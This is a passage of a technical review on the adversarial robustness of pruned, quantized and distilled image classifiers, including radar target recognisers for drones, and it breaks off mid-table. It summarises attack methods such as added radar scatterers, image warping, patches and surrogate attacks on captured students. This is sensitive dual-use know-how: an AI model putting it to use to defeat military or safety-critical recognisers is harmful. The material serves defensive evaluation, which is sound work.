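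Pruning and quantization both move the network's decision boundaries, and a robust network can tolerate less movement. For example, suppose the pixel that decides the class has brightness 100 in an image of a truck and 120 in an image of a ship, with the boundary at 110. If compression moves the boundary to 115, the network still classifies both unaltered images correctly. But an attacker who can darken the ship's pixel by 8 brings it to 112, which the network now classifies as a truck. Clean accuracy can therefore stay the same while robust accuracy falls.

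*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) describes how each layer adds its own rounding error, which later layers can amplify until the network's answer changes. Rounding the values that pass between layers can either remove an attacker's perturbation or enlarge it. If values are rounded to the nearest whole number, a value that an attack moves from 2.1 to 2.3 still rounds to 2, so the perturbation disappears. But a value moved from 2.4 to 2.6 rounds to 3 instead of 2, so a shift of 0.2 becomes a shift of 1.

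*Defensive Quantization* (2019) trains the network to keep perturbations small by penalising each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. If each of 18 layers magnified a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, it would end up about 27 times as large. At a factor of 0.9 per layer, it would shrink to 15% of its original size, and rounding during quantization would be more likely to remove it.

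### Pruning a robust network instead of distilling it

Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, started with a WideResNet-34-10 that had 88.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They removed three quarters of its weights and retrained the rest on unaltered images. Retraining with the class labels as targets raised clean accuracy to 93.59% but reduced robust accuracy to 0%. With the original network's soft labels as targets, robust accuracy was 48.26%. The full method, PwoA, also includes a loss term that penalizes internal layers for depending on irrelevant image detail, which raised robust accuracy to 49.03%.

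Hard labels were as damaging here as in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*. Adding a class-label loss with only a thousandth of the distillation term's weight cut PwoA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 26.44% to 0.08%. Clean-image distillation probably works better in PwoA than it did from a WideResNet to a MobileNetV2 because the pruned network starts with its teacher's weights.

At about the same network size, ordinary robust distillation still looks slightly better than pruning for robustness. After PwoA removed fifteen sixteenths of the weights, the WideResNet had about 2.9 million left and 43.33% robust accuracy, or 48.44% when a fifth of the training images were attacked. A slightly smaller MobileNetV2 reached 50.17% with RSLAD and a teacher of similar robustness. The pruned network was more accurate on clean images, at 88.10% against 83.40%.

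Jian and colleagues also found that pruned networks were up to 10.47 points more robust than narrower WideResNets trained from scratch. That baseline seems weak, because the gap implies that the narrow network had about 33% robust accuracy, whereas Zi and colleagues got 46.32% from a MobileNetV2 with adversarial training alone.

A developer can remove far more than fifteen sixteenths of the weights with the right method. Piras and colleagues retested published methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracies for a ResNet-18 after unstructured pruning:

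| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| Flying Bird | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| PwoA | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| Smallest weights, same share in every layer | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Smallest weights, share varies by layer | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

HARP and Flying Bird determine how much to remove from each layer, and Piras and colleagues suggest this is why they do best. The last two rows support this, since removing a different share from each layer gained up to seven points without changing how the method scores weights.

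HARP removed 99% of a ResNet-18's parameters, leaving about 110,000 weights, and the pruned network was almost as robust as the full ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained adversarially (45.83%). Pruning still lowered robustness by four points from the 49.48% of HARP's starting network, and the device must also store the position of each remaining weight. With structured pruning, which saves computation on more kinds of chip, the best ResNet-18 had a robustness of 44.30% after losing 90% of its parameters.

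In ProARD, Mousavi and colleagues also create students by structured removal, cutting them out of one large network, but they train that network in preparation for the removal.

### Compressing robust radar classifiers

The closest evidence from target recognition is *ARMOR*, in which Wickramasinghe and colleagues compress robust classifiers of radar images in four steps:

1. Train the network on ten-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.
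2. Remove channels one at a time and test robustness after each removal.
3. Train the pruned network for ten more passes on attacked images.
4. Convert the weights of the convolutional and fully connected layers to 8 bits.

The choice of channel in step 2 depends on a priority score:

priority = predicted hardware saving / saliency

A channel's pruning priority is the saving from removing it, in operations, latency or chip resources, divided by its saliency. Saliency estimates how much the loss would change if the channel's output became zero. It is the average of the output times the slope of the loss with respect to that output. With savings counted in millions of operations, a channel that would save 4 million and has a saliency of 0.02 has a priority of 200. Another that would save 6 million but has a saliency of 0.06 has a priority of 100, so the first channel is removed.

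The saliency formula uses unaltered images, so it measures a channel's importance for robustness only indirectly, by relying on the network already being robust. The test after each removal measures robustness more directly, by running 20-step PGD on a small set of images. Pruning stops once robust accuracy has dropped by more than 5% of its starting value. For a network that started at 75.42%, the limit would be about 71.7%.

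Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested three networks on the ten vehicle classes of MSTAR. AlexNet is a general image classifier from 2012. Two-Stream was designed for radar and extracts local and global features in parallel. Attn-CNN is a small radar network with an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the most useful features. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

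| Network | Version | Size (MB) | Operations (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Original | 228.12 | 236 | 92.29% | 75.42% |
| AlexNet | 8-bit only | 57.03 | 236 | 92.08% | 74.72% |
| AlexNet | Pruned only | 50.00 | 77 | 92.49% | 73.94% |
| AlexNet | Pruned and 8-bit | 12.50 | 77 | 92.41% | 73.11% |
| Attn-CNN | Original | 1.96 | 585 | 97.57% | 75.71% |
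| Attn-CNN | Pruned and 8-bit | 0.54 | 123 | 97.48% | 73.77% |
| Two-Stream | Original | 1.01 | 236 | 94.76% | 83.79% |
| Two-Stream | Pruned and 8-bit | 0.18 | 62 | 94.06% | 82.47% |

AlexNet became 18 times smaller and lost 2.31 points of robust accuracy. The other two networks lost 1.94 and 1.32 points. Each robust accuracy has a standard error of just under one point, so the true losses could be somewhat larger or close to zero. The smaller networks also got ten extra passes of adversarial training that the originals did not, which may hide part of the loss. One pruned Attn-CNN reached 77.61%, higher than the original.

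How much time and energy pruning saves depends on the chip. On a large FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular network, pruning cut the 8-bit AlexNet's time per image from 0.98 to 0.22 milliseconds and its energy from 25 to 6 millijoules. On a graphics card, converting AlexNet to 8 bits cut the time from 1.08 to 0.41 milliseconds and the energy from 170 to 29 millijoules. Pruning it as well made almost no difference, because the card's software handles irregular numbers of channels inefficiently.

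Faster versions can also lose more robustness. On a smaller FPGA, comparable to those in satellites, the version of AlexNet pruned for latency took 0.49 milliseconds instead of 2.55, but its robust accuracy was 71.59%, about three percentage points below the unpruned 8-bit version.

These are PGD scores, so AutoAttack would probably lower them. When Piras and colleagues retested pruned CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points below the PGD figures in the original papers, though the amount of pruning did not always match. If AutoAttack lowered the scores of the original and compressed radar networks equally, compression would still reduce robust accuracy only slightly, but nobody has tested whether it does.

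### Size as a measure of capacity

The original Two-Stream network is 226 times smaller than AlexNet and 8.4 points more robust. Even after compression to 0.18 MB, it is seven points more robust than the full 228 MB AlexNet. On MSTAR, the choice of network therefore affected robustness several times as much as compressing the Two-Stream network did.

File size is a poor guide to capacity when the designs differ. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in fully connected layers, which use each weight once per image. A convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions, which is how two networks of such different sizes can both need 236 million operations. The number of operations does not predict robustness either. Attn-CNN needs about two and a half times as many operations as AlexNet but is about equally robust.

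These results do not contradict the link between capacity and robustness that Mądry and colleagues found, because their experiments widened networks of a single design. The results here suggest that a well-designed network with about 250,000 parameters can be fairly robust on an easy dataset like MSTAR. AlexNet's 57 million parameters may have been a disadvantage, since a large network can easily memorise such a small training set.

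HARP's pruned ResNet-18 supports the same conclusion on photographs. It was adversarially trained without a separate teacher and is about twenty times smaller than a MobileNetV2, yet its robustness is less than a point lower. Starting with a large network may still help, because training can then find a good small network inside it.

*ARMOR* does not include distillation. A natural next experiment would be to train Two-Stream with a robust teacher before compressing it. If the student started above 83.79% and lost the same one or two points in compression, distillation would be worthwhile for radar; otherwise, choosing a suitable network and training it adversarially would be enough.

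### Ships with 500 training images

Wickramasinghe and colleagues repeated the procedure on FUSAR-Ship, using five classes of ship with 500 training and 4,006 test images. All three networks were weak before compression:

| Network | Clean accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, pruned and 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 54.52% | 42.36% | 40.74% |
| AlexNet | 44.96% | 39.04% | 38.99% |
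| Two-Stream | 52.05% | 41.81% | 41.29% |

Compression lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.6 points. This is weak evidence that compression is safe when images are few, because these networks had little robustness to lose. The classes are also very unequal in size. A network that usually predicts the most common class can score well above the 20% expected from random guessing, and an attack rarely changes its prediction because the network hardly uses the image. This could explain why AlexNet's robust accuracy is only six points below its clean accuracy.

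Clean accuracy was also low, so the networks had trouble telling these ships apart even without an attack. The low scores under attack therefore do not show that 500 images are too few for robust learning in particular. Class imbalance and the difficulty of the images may matter as much as how many there are.

### Whether 8-bit networks are harder to attack

Some studies have found 8-bit networks much harder to attack than the 32-bit originals. Costa and Pinto, in *David and Goliath* (2024), attacked undefended networks for small devices in both forms. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, list their CIFAR-10 results:

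| Attack | What the attack uses | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | Class scores | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack (ℓ∞) | Class scores | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Boundary Attack | Final class only | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| GeoDA | Final class only | 11.0% | 13.0% |

The ZOO attack had no effect on the 8-bit network. ZOO estimates a gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the class scores respond. Costa and Pinto argue that rounding can erase a small change, making the estimated gradient zero, or amplify a larger one, making the estimate far too big.

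Attacks that use only the predicted class worked about equally well on the 8-bit and 32-bit networks, which suggests that the 8-bit network was not really robust. However, they needed larger perturbations against the 8-bit network. The Boundary Attack's largest pixel change was 0.08 on that network and 0.01 on the 32-bit one, compared with a usual budget of about 0.03. Some of the 8-bit network's extra resistance may therefore be real, or the search may have been less efficient.

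Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the rounding by training a 32-bit imitation of the 8-bit network, attacking the imitation with PGD, and giving the resulting images to the 8-bit network. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit network and from 84.8% to 40.2% for its 32-bit version. On a second task, detecting people in photographs, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 75.7% and the 32-bit version's fell from 86.5% to 74.4%.

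They conclude that earlier attacks were ill suited to 8-bit networks, and the results support this. They also say their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, but this is less convincing because it worked almost equally well on the 32-bit networks. The simpler explanation is that both versions are about equally vulnerable. The 38.0% figure also doesn't measure how robust the 8-bit network is, since attacks developed on an imitation of a network are usually weaker than attacks developed on the network itself.

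Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested direct attacks and attacks that cross between precisions. Their networks classify recordings of brain activity by the movement a person is imagining, with four possible classes. They simulated the 8-bit networks in software, which let them compute usable gradients despite the rounding. For one of the two designs, EEGNet, the results were:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
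|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% |

Neither 8-bit version was more robust than the original. The most heavily pruned network had the highest accuracy under attack, but only because its predictions were close to random on every recording.

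To measure how well attacks cross from one version to another, Rehman and Shafique divide the accuracy lost to a transferred attack by the accuracy lost to a direct one:

transfer efficiency = (clean − transferred) / (clean − direct)

Attacks made on the 32-bit EEGNet left the 8-bit network with 22.78% accuracy, so the efficiency was (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57), or 0.994. For attacks made on the 8-bit network and used against the 32-bit one, it was 0.997. An opponent who obtains the full-precision version of a recogniser could therefore attack the 8-bit version almost as effectively as if they had the 8-bit version itself. Pruning half the weights reduced the two efficiencies to 0.963 and 0.928, because it changed the network's input gradients more than rounding did.

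Rehman and Shafique then ran the 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer used in robots. Its outputs matched the simulation on 95% to 98% of recordings, clean or attacked, so the simulated results probably hold on the device. The second design ran 26% faster with 8 bits, but EEGNet took twice as long because some of its layers still ran at 32 bits and converting between the formats took time.

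Brain signals are very different from target imagery, and none of these networks had adversarial training. *ARMOR* gives the best evidence for robust networks. Rounding its unpruned radar networks to 8 bits lowered robust accuracy on MSTAR by less than one percentage point in all three cases.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, report a much larger loss. Post-training quantization cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 74.53% to 62.85%. But clean accuracy fell further, from 78.25% to 65.29%, so the rounding damaged the network in general. The 74.53% figure is also implausible, because it exceeds the robust accuracy of the best network on RobustBench and is less than four points below the network's own clean accuracy. In the same test, an undefended network with quantization-aware training kept 52.64% under PGD,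 against 3.21% at full precision. Gradient masking is the likely cause.

### Patches, noise and lower precision

An adversarial patch is a small, visible area, such as a sticker, in which the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. Guesmi and colleagues made 6-by-6-pixel patches using 32-bit CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on lower-precision versions. One type of patch fooled a 32-bit VGG-16 classifier 87.17% of the time and a 2-bit version 76.67% of the time. For a second type, the success rate fell from 95.71% to 48.90%. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the first type's success rate against a ResNet-34 fell from 98.08% to 52.25%.

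Guesmi and colleagues summarise these results as success rates above 70% even at 2 bits, but only some of their tests reached that level. Low precision weakens patches, sometimes greatly, but about half or more still worked in these examples. Patches produce signals inside the network that are too strong for rounding to erase.

The QADT-R defence trains a network on patches while randomly changing the network's precision. Patch attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time against an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network trained this way, compared with 46.7% after ordinary training on patches. With kinds of patch not used in training, the rates were 26.7% and 73.7%. QADT-R also adds random disturbances to the gradients during training to make patches harder to optimise, so an attack designed for this defence might succeed more often.

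Quantization can also reduce accuracy more on degraded images than on clean ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) rounded the weights of a DeiT-Small, a transformer for image classification, to 4 bits. Its accuracy fell from 79.85% to 78.94% on clean ImageNet photographs, and from 39.46% to 33.84% on photographs with severely altered contrast. Quantization also lowered accuracy by about four points under each of three kinds of heavy noise. A drone's camera will encounter poor contrast and noise far more often than adversarial examples.

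Recti-Q repairs some of the damage with a small trainable correction to the last layer, which adds 0.34 MB to a 26 MB network. It recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost to altered contrast, but less than half a point for each kind of noise. 4-bit rounding seemed to harm a ResNet-50 much less, lowering its score by only 0.15 points under one kind of noise. However, the ResNet-50's file shrank only from 98 to 91 MB, so most of its weights probably stayed at full precision.

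## Testing a distilled recogniser, from pixel attacks to radar

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the attack and images used to measure it. One distilled student scored 50% under AutoAttack, but 35% on attacked photographs from unfamiliar sources and 27% under unfamiliar kinds of attack. On radar images, training a small network against PGD gave it almost no protection from a few added bright points. The evidence below on gradient masking, unfamiliar data and certified robustness comes from photographs, and the evidence on radar attacks comes from MSTAR.

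### Detecting gradient masking

PGD can fail because a network is robust or because of gradient masking, as with defensive distillation and probably some 8-bit networks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a list of warning signs of masking in 2018:

- The single-step FGSM fools the network more often than PGD does.
- An attack that uses only the network's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
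- Random changes within the budget find adversarial examples that PGD misses.
- Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows. With an unlimited budget an attack can replace the whole image, so accuracy should reach zero.

Lee and Chung report enough results to make the first two checks on a ResNet-18 trained with SAAD, their method that gives little weight to images on which the teacher is almost certain. Its accuracy was 59.74% under FGSM, 52.89% under 20-step PGD and 50.35% under AutoAttack. Under three attacks that use only the model's outputs (RayS, Square Attack and SPSA), its accuracy was between 55% and 60%. The stronger attacks lowered accuracy more, as expected, so neither check suggests masking. The SAAD student also beat the RSLAD student by 7 to 8 points under all three output-only attacks.

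A developer should repeat these checks on the version that will run on the device, because rounding to 8 bits can hide gradients that were usable at full precision.

### PGD and AutoAttack on the same students

Even without masking, robust accuracy is higher when measured with PGD than with AutoAttack. The table compares the two on networks that Lee and Chung trained. The teachers are the WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 with 42.66% for CIFAR-100.

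| Student and dataset | Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 42.34% | 40.85% | 1.49 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.81% | 46.46% | 2.35 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 47.17% | 44.42% | 2.75 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SAAD | 53.39% | 50.34% | 3.05 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.90% | 46.50% | 3.40 |
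| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | SAAD | 53.69% | 49.88% | 3.81 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 19.65% | 18.66% | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 25.12% | 22.32% | 2.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | 27.27% | 22.66% | 4.61 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | SAAD | 32.71% | 27.58% | 5.13 |

PGD overestimates the robustness of distilled students more than that of networks trained without a teacher, so a comparison using PGD alone favours distillation. On CIFAR-100, RSLAD leads TRADES by 2.15 points under PGD but by only 0.34 under AutoAttack.

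Most of the CIFAR-100 difference comes from what the attack tries to maximise. Lee and Chung also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes. It cut the RSLAD student's accuracy from 27.27% to 23.91%, about three quarters of the way to the AutoAttack figure. PGD raises cross-entropy, which it can do by moving probability from the correct class to many others, but the network's answer changes only when one of them overtakes the correct class. A hundred classes give PGD more ways to raise the loss without changing the answer, which may be why the gap is wider on CIFAR-100.

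### Unfamiliar images and unfamiliar attacks

AutoAttack still uses the standard test photographs and the budget the student trained for. Lee and Chung also tested their students on OODRobustBench, which changes the images in some tests and the attack in others. The changed images include photographs from other sources and photographs with noise or blur. The six unseen attacks include perturbations larger than 8/255 and changes that a pixel budget does not describe. The students below are ResNet-18s, and their teacher is the overconfident WideResNet-28-10 with 63.38% robust accuracy.

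| Method | AutoAttack, standard images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, shifted images | Accuracy under unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 74.97% | 27.25% | 20.77% |
| IGDM | 44.76% | 71.19% | 30.40% | 24.83% |
| SAAD | 50.35% | 74.47% | 35.36% | 27.19% |

The shift hurts robustness more than it hurts ordinary recognition. The SAAD student's clean accuracy on standard images is 83.69%, so about 60% of its correct answers stay correct under attack. On shifted images, only about 47% do. The two shares are not exactly comparable because the benchmark uses a different attack from AutoAttack on the shifted images, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

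The methods rank in the same order in every robustness test, so AutoAttack on standard images was a reasonable guide to which student was best, but it didn't reliably predict how well that student would do in the other tests. SAAD's lead over IGDM also shrinks, from 5.6 points to 2.4 under unseen attacks. A radar recogniser faces comparable shifts whenever the viewing angle, the background or the sensor changes.

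### What a captured student reveals

Opponents can recover a crashed drone and the recogniser on it. Huang and colleagues cite the higher risk of attack on networks in the field as a reason to make students robust. An opponent who extracts the weights can develop attacks directly on the student, and these should work on every other device that carries the same network. The teacher becomes relevant if it is also deployed, for example at a ground station, or if it has trained other students.

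A teacher and its student may share weaknesses because they often learn from the same images and the student copies the teacher's answers. Methods such as KDIGA and IGDM may add to this overlap by also matching the two networks' input gradients. A rough measure of the overlap is the share of transferable images, on which an attack on the student also shifts the teacher's output. With the strongest CIFAR-10 teacher, Lee and Chung found that this share was 20% with RSLAD and 33% with SAAD. The SAAD student, which was more robust, was therefore also the better surrogate for attacking the teacher, although robust teachers usually still chose the correct class.

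Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, prove a theorem about this kind of copying. Their attacker cannot read the teacher's weights but can send it images and read the class probabilities it returns. The attacker trains a student on those answers, attacks the student, and checks whether the result also fools the teacher. If it does not, the teacher's answer becomes new training data for the next student. The theorem guarantees that an attack eventually transfers to the teacher, under these conditions:

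- Every student matches the teacher's class on all its training images, and its probabilities match to within a small tolerance. The tolerance has to be small compared with the gap between the student's two most likely classes.
- The difference between student and teacher never changes too steeply near the image under attack, and a single limit on the steepness holds for all the students.
- Every student has an adversarial example within the allowed distance, and the attack finds it.

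The proof relies on the allowed region being bounded, so an endless series of adversarial examples inside it must contain some that lie extremely close together. Eventually a new example will land next to an old one, where the student has already learned the teacher's answer. Because the difference between the two networks' outputs changes slowly between nearby images, they nearly agree on the new example too, and the image that fools the student also fools the teacher.

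The theorem does not limit how many rounds this takes or imply that every teacher can be fooled. If no image within the allowed distance fools the teacher, which is what robust training aims for, the conclusion is false, so at least one condition must fail. The experiments used a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a much easier target than a robust teacher. An opponent who holds a captured student but cannot query the teacher cannot make the repeated corrections that the guarantee depends on.

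A developer who plans to keep using the teacher can attack the students before deploying them and measure how often the resulting images fool the teacher.

### Pixel budgets and physical targets

An opponent who wants to disguise a vehicle from a drone can normally change the vehicle or its surroundings, but cannot directly edit the image that the drone's sensor then forms. A perturbation budget of 8/255 therefore allows some changes the opponent cannot make and excludes some that they can.

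Paint, netting or an added object can change some pixels by most of the brightness range, far more than the 8/255 limit allows. Within that limit, though, the attacker can set every pixel separately and with perfect precision. A physical change has to work from many distances and angles, and noise and image processing may wipe out its finer detail. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on accuracy against physical disguise.

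The gap is wider for radar because a radar image is computed from echoes. A change to the vehicle alters the echoes, and the processing then spreads the effect over neighbouring pixels in a pattern that depends on the radar.

### Added scatterers

Much of a vehicle's radar image consists of bright responses from its corners, edges and flat surfaces, which engineers call scatterers. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) built an attack from a standard physical model of these responses, which describes each scatterer by a few properties, such as position, strength and size. The attack searches over those properties instead of over pixels, so every change looks like the response of some simple object.

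Against eight undefended networks on MSTAR, one added scatterer caused errors on 53.7% of images on average, and three caused errors on 87.2%. The group then trained AConvNet, a radar network with about 300,000 parameters, in three ways:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained against PGD | Trained against scatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 41.9% | 86.5% | 13.4% |
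| One scatterer | 39.6% | 39.3% | 80.8% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |

Training against PGD more than doubled accuracy under PGD but barely changed accuracy against scatterers. Training against scatterers greatly improved accuracy against them but left the network more vulnerable to PGD than an undefended one. This is the clearest evidence that a student's robustness to pixel attacks may be of little use in a radar recogniser. If the teacher were trained only against PGD, the student would have no obvious way to learn resistance to scatterers.

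Pixel-attack results can also mislead a developer who is choosing a network, because the ranking can reverse under a scatterer attack. With pixel changes limited to about 0.8/255, PGD fooled an undefended MobileNetV2 every time and AConvNet 2.3% of the time. A single scatterer fooled MobileNetV2 39.5% of the time and AConvNet 60.4%. MobileNetV2 received enlarged images, which may explain part of the reversal.

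Scatterer attacks survive image processing better than pixel attacks do. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, cut PGD's average success rate from 42.4% to 3.1%, but the single-scatterer attack's only from 53.7% to 40.1%. Attacks with three scatterers also transferred between networks 25.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% for PGD, though the pixel budget was very small. An opponent who captures a student might therefore be able to use scatterers to fool other radar networks more often than pixel tests suggest.

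All these results come from adding simulated responses to existing images. A real object would have to produce the intended response in someone else's radar image, at an angle the attacker does not control, so success rates in the field could be much lower.

### Warped images

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. It allows larger shifts in the background than in the centre, where the vehicle is. The attack succeeds partly because networks trained on MSTAR rely on the ground around a vehicle as well as the vehicle.

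Against an adversarially trained ResNet, warping succeeded 62.95% of the time and PGD 48.33%. On eight undefended networks, the average rates were 78.62% and 72.95% respectively. That PGD rate looks low, because the group's image-quality scores imply typical pixel changes of about 7/255, and PGD changes of that size reduce undefended photograph classifiers to near-zero accuracy. The group may not have tuned its PGD attack well, in which case warping's advantage would be smaller. But the adversarially trained network still misclassified most of the warped images, so its protection against pixel changes did not extend to warping.

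Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a distortion is still hard to produce physically. For now, the attack is more useful for testing whether a network depends on the background than for modelling what an opponent would do.

### Defences on MSTAR

Adversarial training is the defence with the most MSTAR results, and those results vary widely. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) covers five networks trained against PGD perturbations of up to 1/255. They kept 70% to 90% accuracy under attacks of that size but failed almost completely at 3/255. By contrast, the radar networks of Wickramasinghe and colleagues kept 75% to 84% accuracy at 8/255.

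The training budget probably explains much of this, since one group trained against attacks eight times as large as the other's. The groups also prepared the images differently. The strength of radar echoes varies far more than the brightness of a photograph, and developers must choose how to fit it into a fixed range of pixel values. A budget of 8/255 may therefore correspond to quite different physical changes in two papers that use the same dataset.

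The 2025 analysis also mapped which pixels influenced each prediction. In its examples, ordinary networks relied heavily on the background, while adversarially trained ones relied more on the target's strong scatterers.

Another group of defences cleans or replaces the image before classification. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) introduces SGCIF-VAE, which uses the target's strongest scattering points to rebuild the image and filters out information that does not help identify the class. It reached over 90% accuracy under weak perturbations and above 60% under stronger ones. "Weak" and "stronger" are the paper's own categories, so these figures are not comparable with scores at 8/255.

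Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, use a generator that redraws the target as if the radar had imaged it from other angles. The classifier labels each new view, and the most common label wins. The group tested the method on 500 MSTAR images:

| Attack | No defence | Vote over ten generated views |
|---|---|---|
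| None | 90.00% | 94.72% |
| PGD, 0.001 of the brightness range | 44.04% | 95.45% |
| PGD, 0.005 of the brightness range | 0.00% | 94.18% |
| One added scatterer, by the method of Peng and colleagues | 53.94% | 91.63% |
| Three added scatterers, by another method | 30.51% | 85.63% |

These are the highest scores against scatterers in any of these studies, but accuracy under PGD hardly changes when the budget grows fivefold, which is one of the warning signs of masking. This is expected when an attack targets only the classifier and the generator then discards the perturbation. A stricter test would attack the generator and classifier together and average over many random views. Even the larger PGD budget is only about 1.3/255.

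The defence would also be hard to run on a small drone, because it needs a diffusion model to generate ten images for every classification. Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out that most researchers working on robust radar recognition have given little attention to efficiency.

*Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (Shen, Chen and Zhong, 2026) presents a defence designed for a small network. Its data are range profiles, which record echo strength along the line of sight and do not form an image. The defence combines adversarial training with a network that removes noise from the input and a detector that flags unusual inputs. On 6,000 measured samples of three types of air target, it cut the attack success rate to 9.2%, while lowering clean accuracy by 2.1 points and increasing delay by less than 20%. The task is easier than MSTAR because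 it has only three classes.

### Robust distillation beyond ordinary photographs

No published study appears to cover robust distillation on radar images. The closest work on a military signal is *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025), which trains a compact transformer to identify how a radio signal is modulated. The student learns to copy a large robust transformer's attention map on attacked signals, a record of how strongly the network weighs each part of its input.

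In *MTFM*, Rogannagari and Islam (2025) transfer robustness on aerial photographs from ResNet-152 or ResNet-50 teachers to a ResNet-18 student. One teacher is trained normally and the other adversarially. Both learn from a dataset whose classes differ from the student's, so the student matches the teachers' internal features rather than their class probabilities.

This is close to the situation of a developer with a rarely imaged target. One of the student datasets, UC Merced, has 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes, which leaves about 70 training images per class. The tests use adversarial patches, and the largest covers about 8% of the image. With that patch, ResNet-18 scored as follows:

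| Training of ResNet-18 | UC Merced, teachers from satellite images | AID, teachers from aerial images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.83% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial training on the student's dataset | 63.66% | 61.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training on the teachers' dataset, then fine-tuning | 72.17% | 68.0% |
| MTFM | 70.17% | 69.9% |

AID is a larger aerial dataset with 10,000 images. Its MTFM student learned from the ResNet-50, and the UC Merced student from the ResNet-152.

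Robustness learned from other imagery helped when there were few images, but a ResNet-18 with adversarial pre-training and no teacher did about as well as the distilled one. The UC Merced test set has only about 210 images, so a two-point difference there is not meaningful. On this evidence, the benefit comes from robust training on the larger dataset, and distillation is one way to transfer it. Distillation is still useful if a developer has the large teacher but not its training images.

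The attack was weak because Rogannagari and Islam made the patches on an undefended network and did not adapt them to the defended students. An opponent with a captured student could mount a stronger attack, so these scores are probably much higher than accuracy under a direct attack.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a particular image. AutoAttack cannot provide such a proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verification program finds a certificate.

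Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a simple way to look for a proof that an attack can't change the model's answer. It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker could give it, then calculates a range for every later value, layer by layer up to the final scores. If the score for truck must be at least 2.1 and no other class can exceed 1.8, the answer must remain truck. If truck's minimum is 1.5 instead, IBP has not found a proof, though the image may still be safe.

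IBP often fails because it ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two values in a layer both equal the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer. More exact programs can take too long on a network that was not trained to be easy to verify.

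Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a student to be both robust and easy to verify. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL( S(x′), T(x) ) + α · L_IBP

The first term is the main part of ARD. L_IBP is the cross-entropy loss for the worst scores that the IBP ranges allow, and α sets the balance. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

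| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
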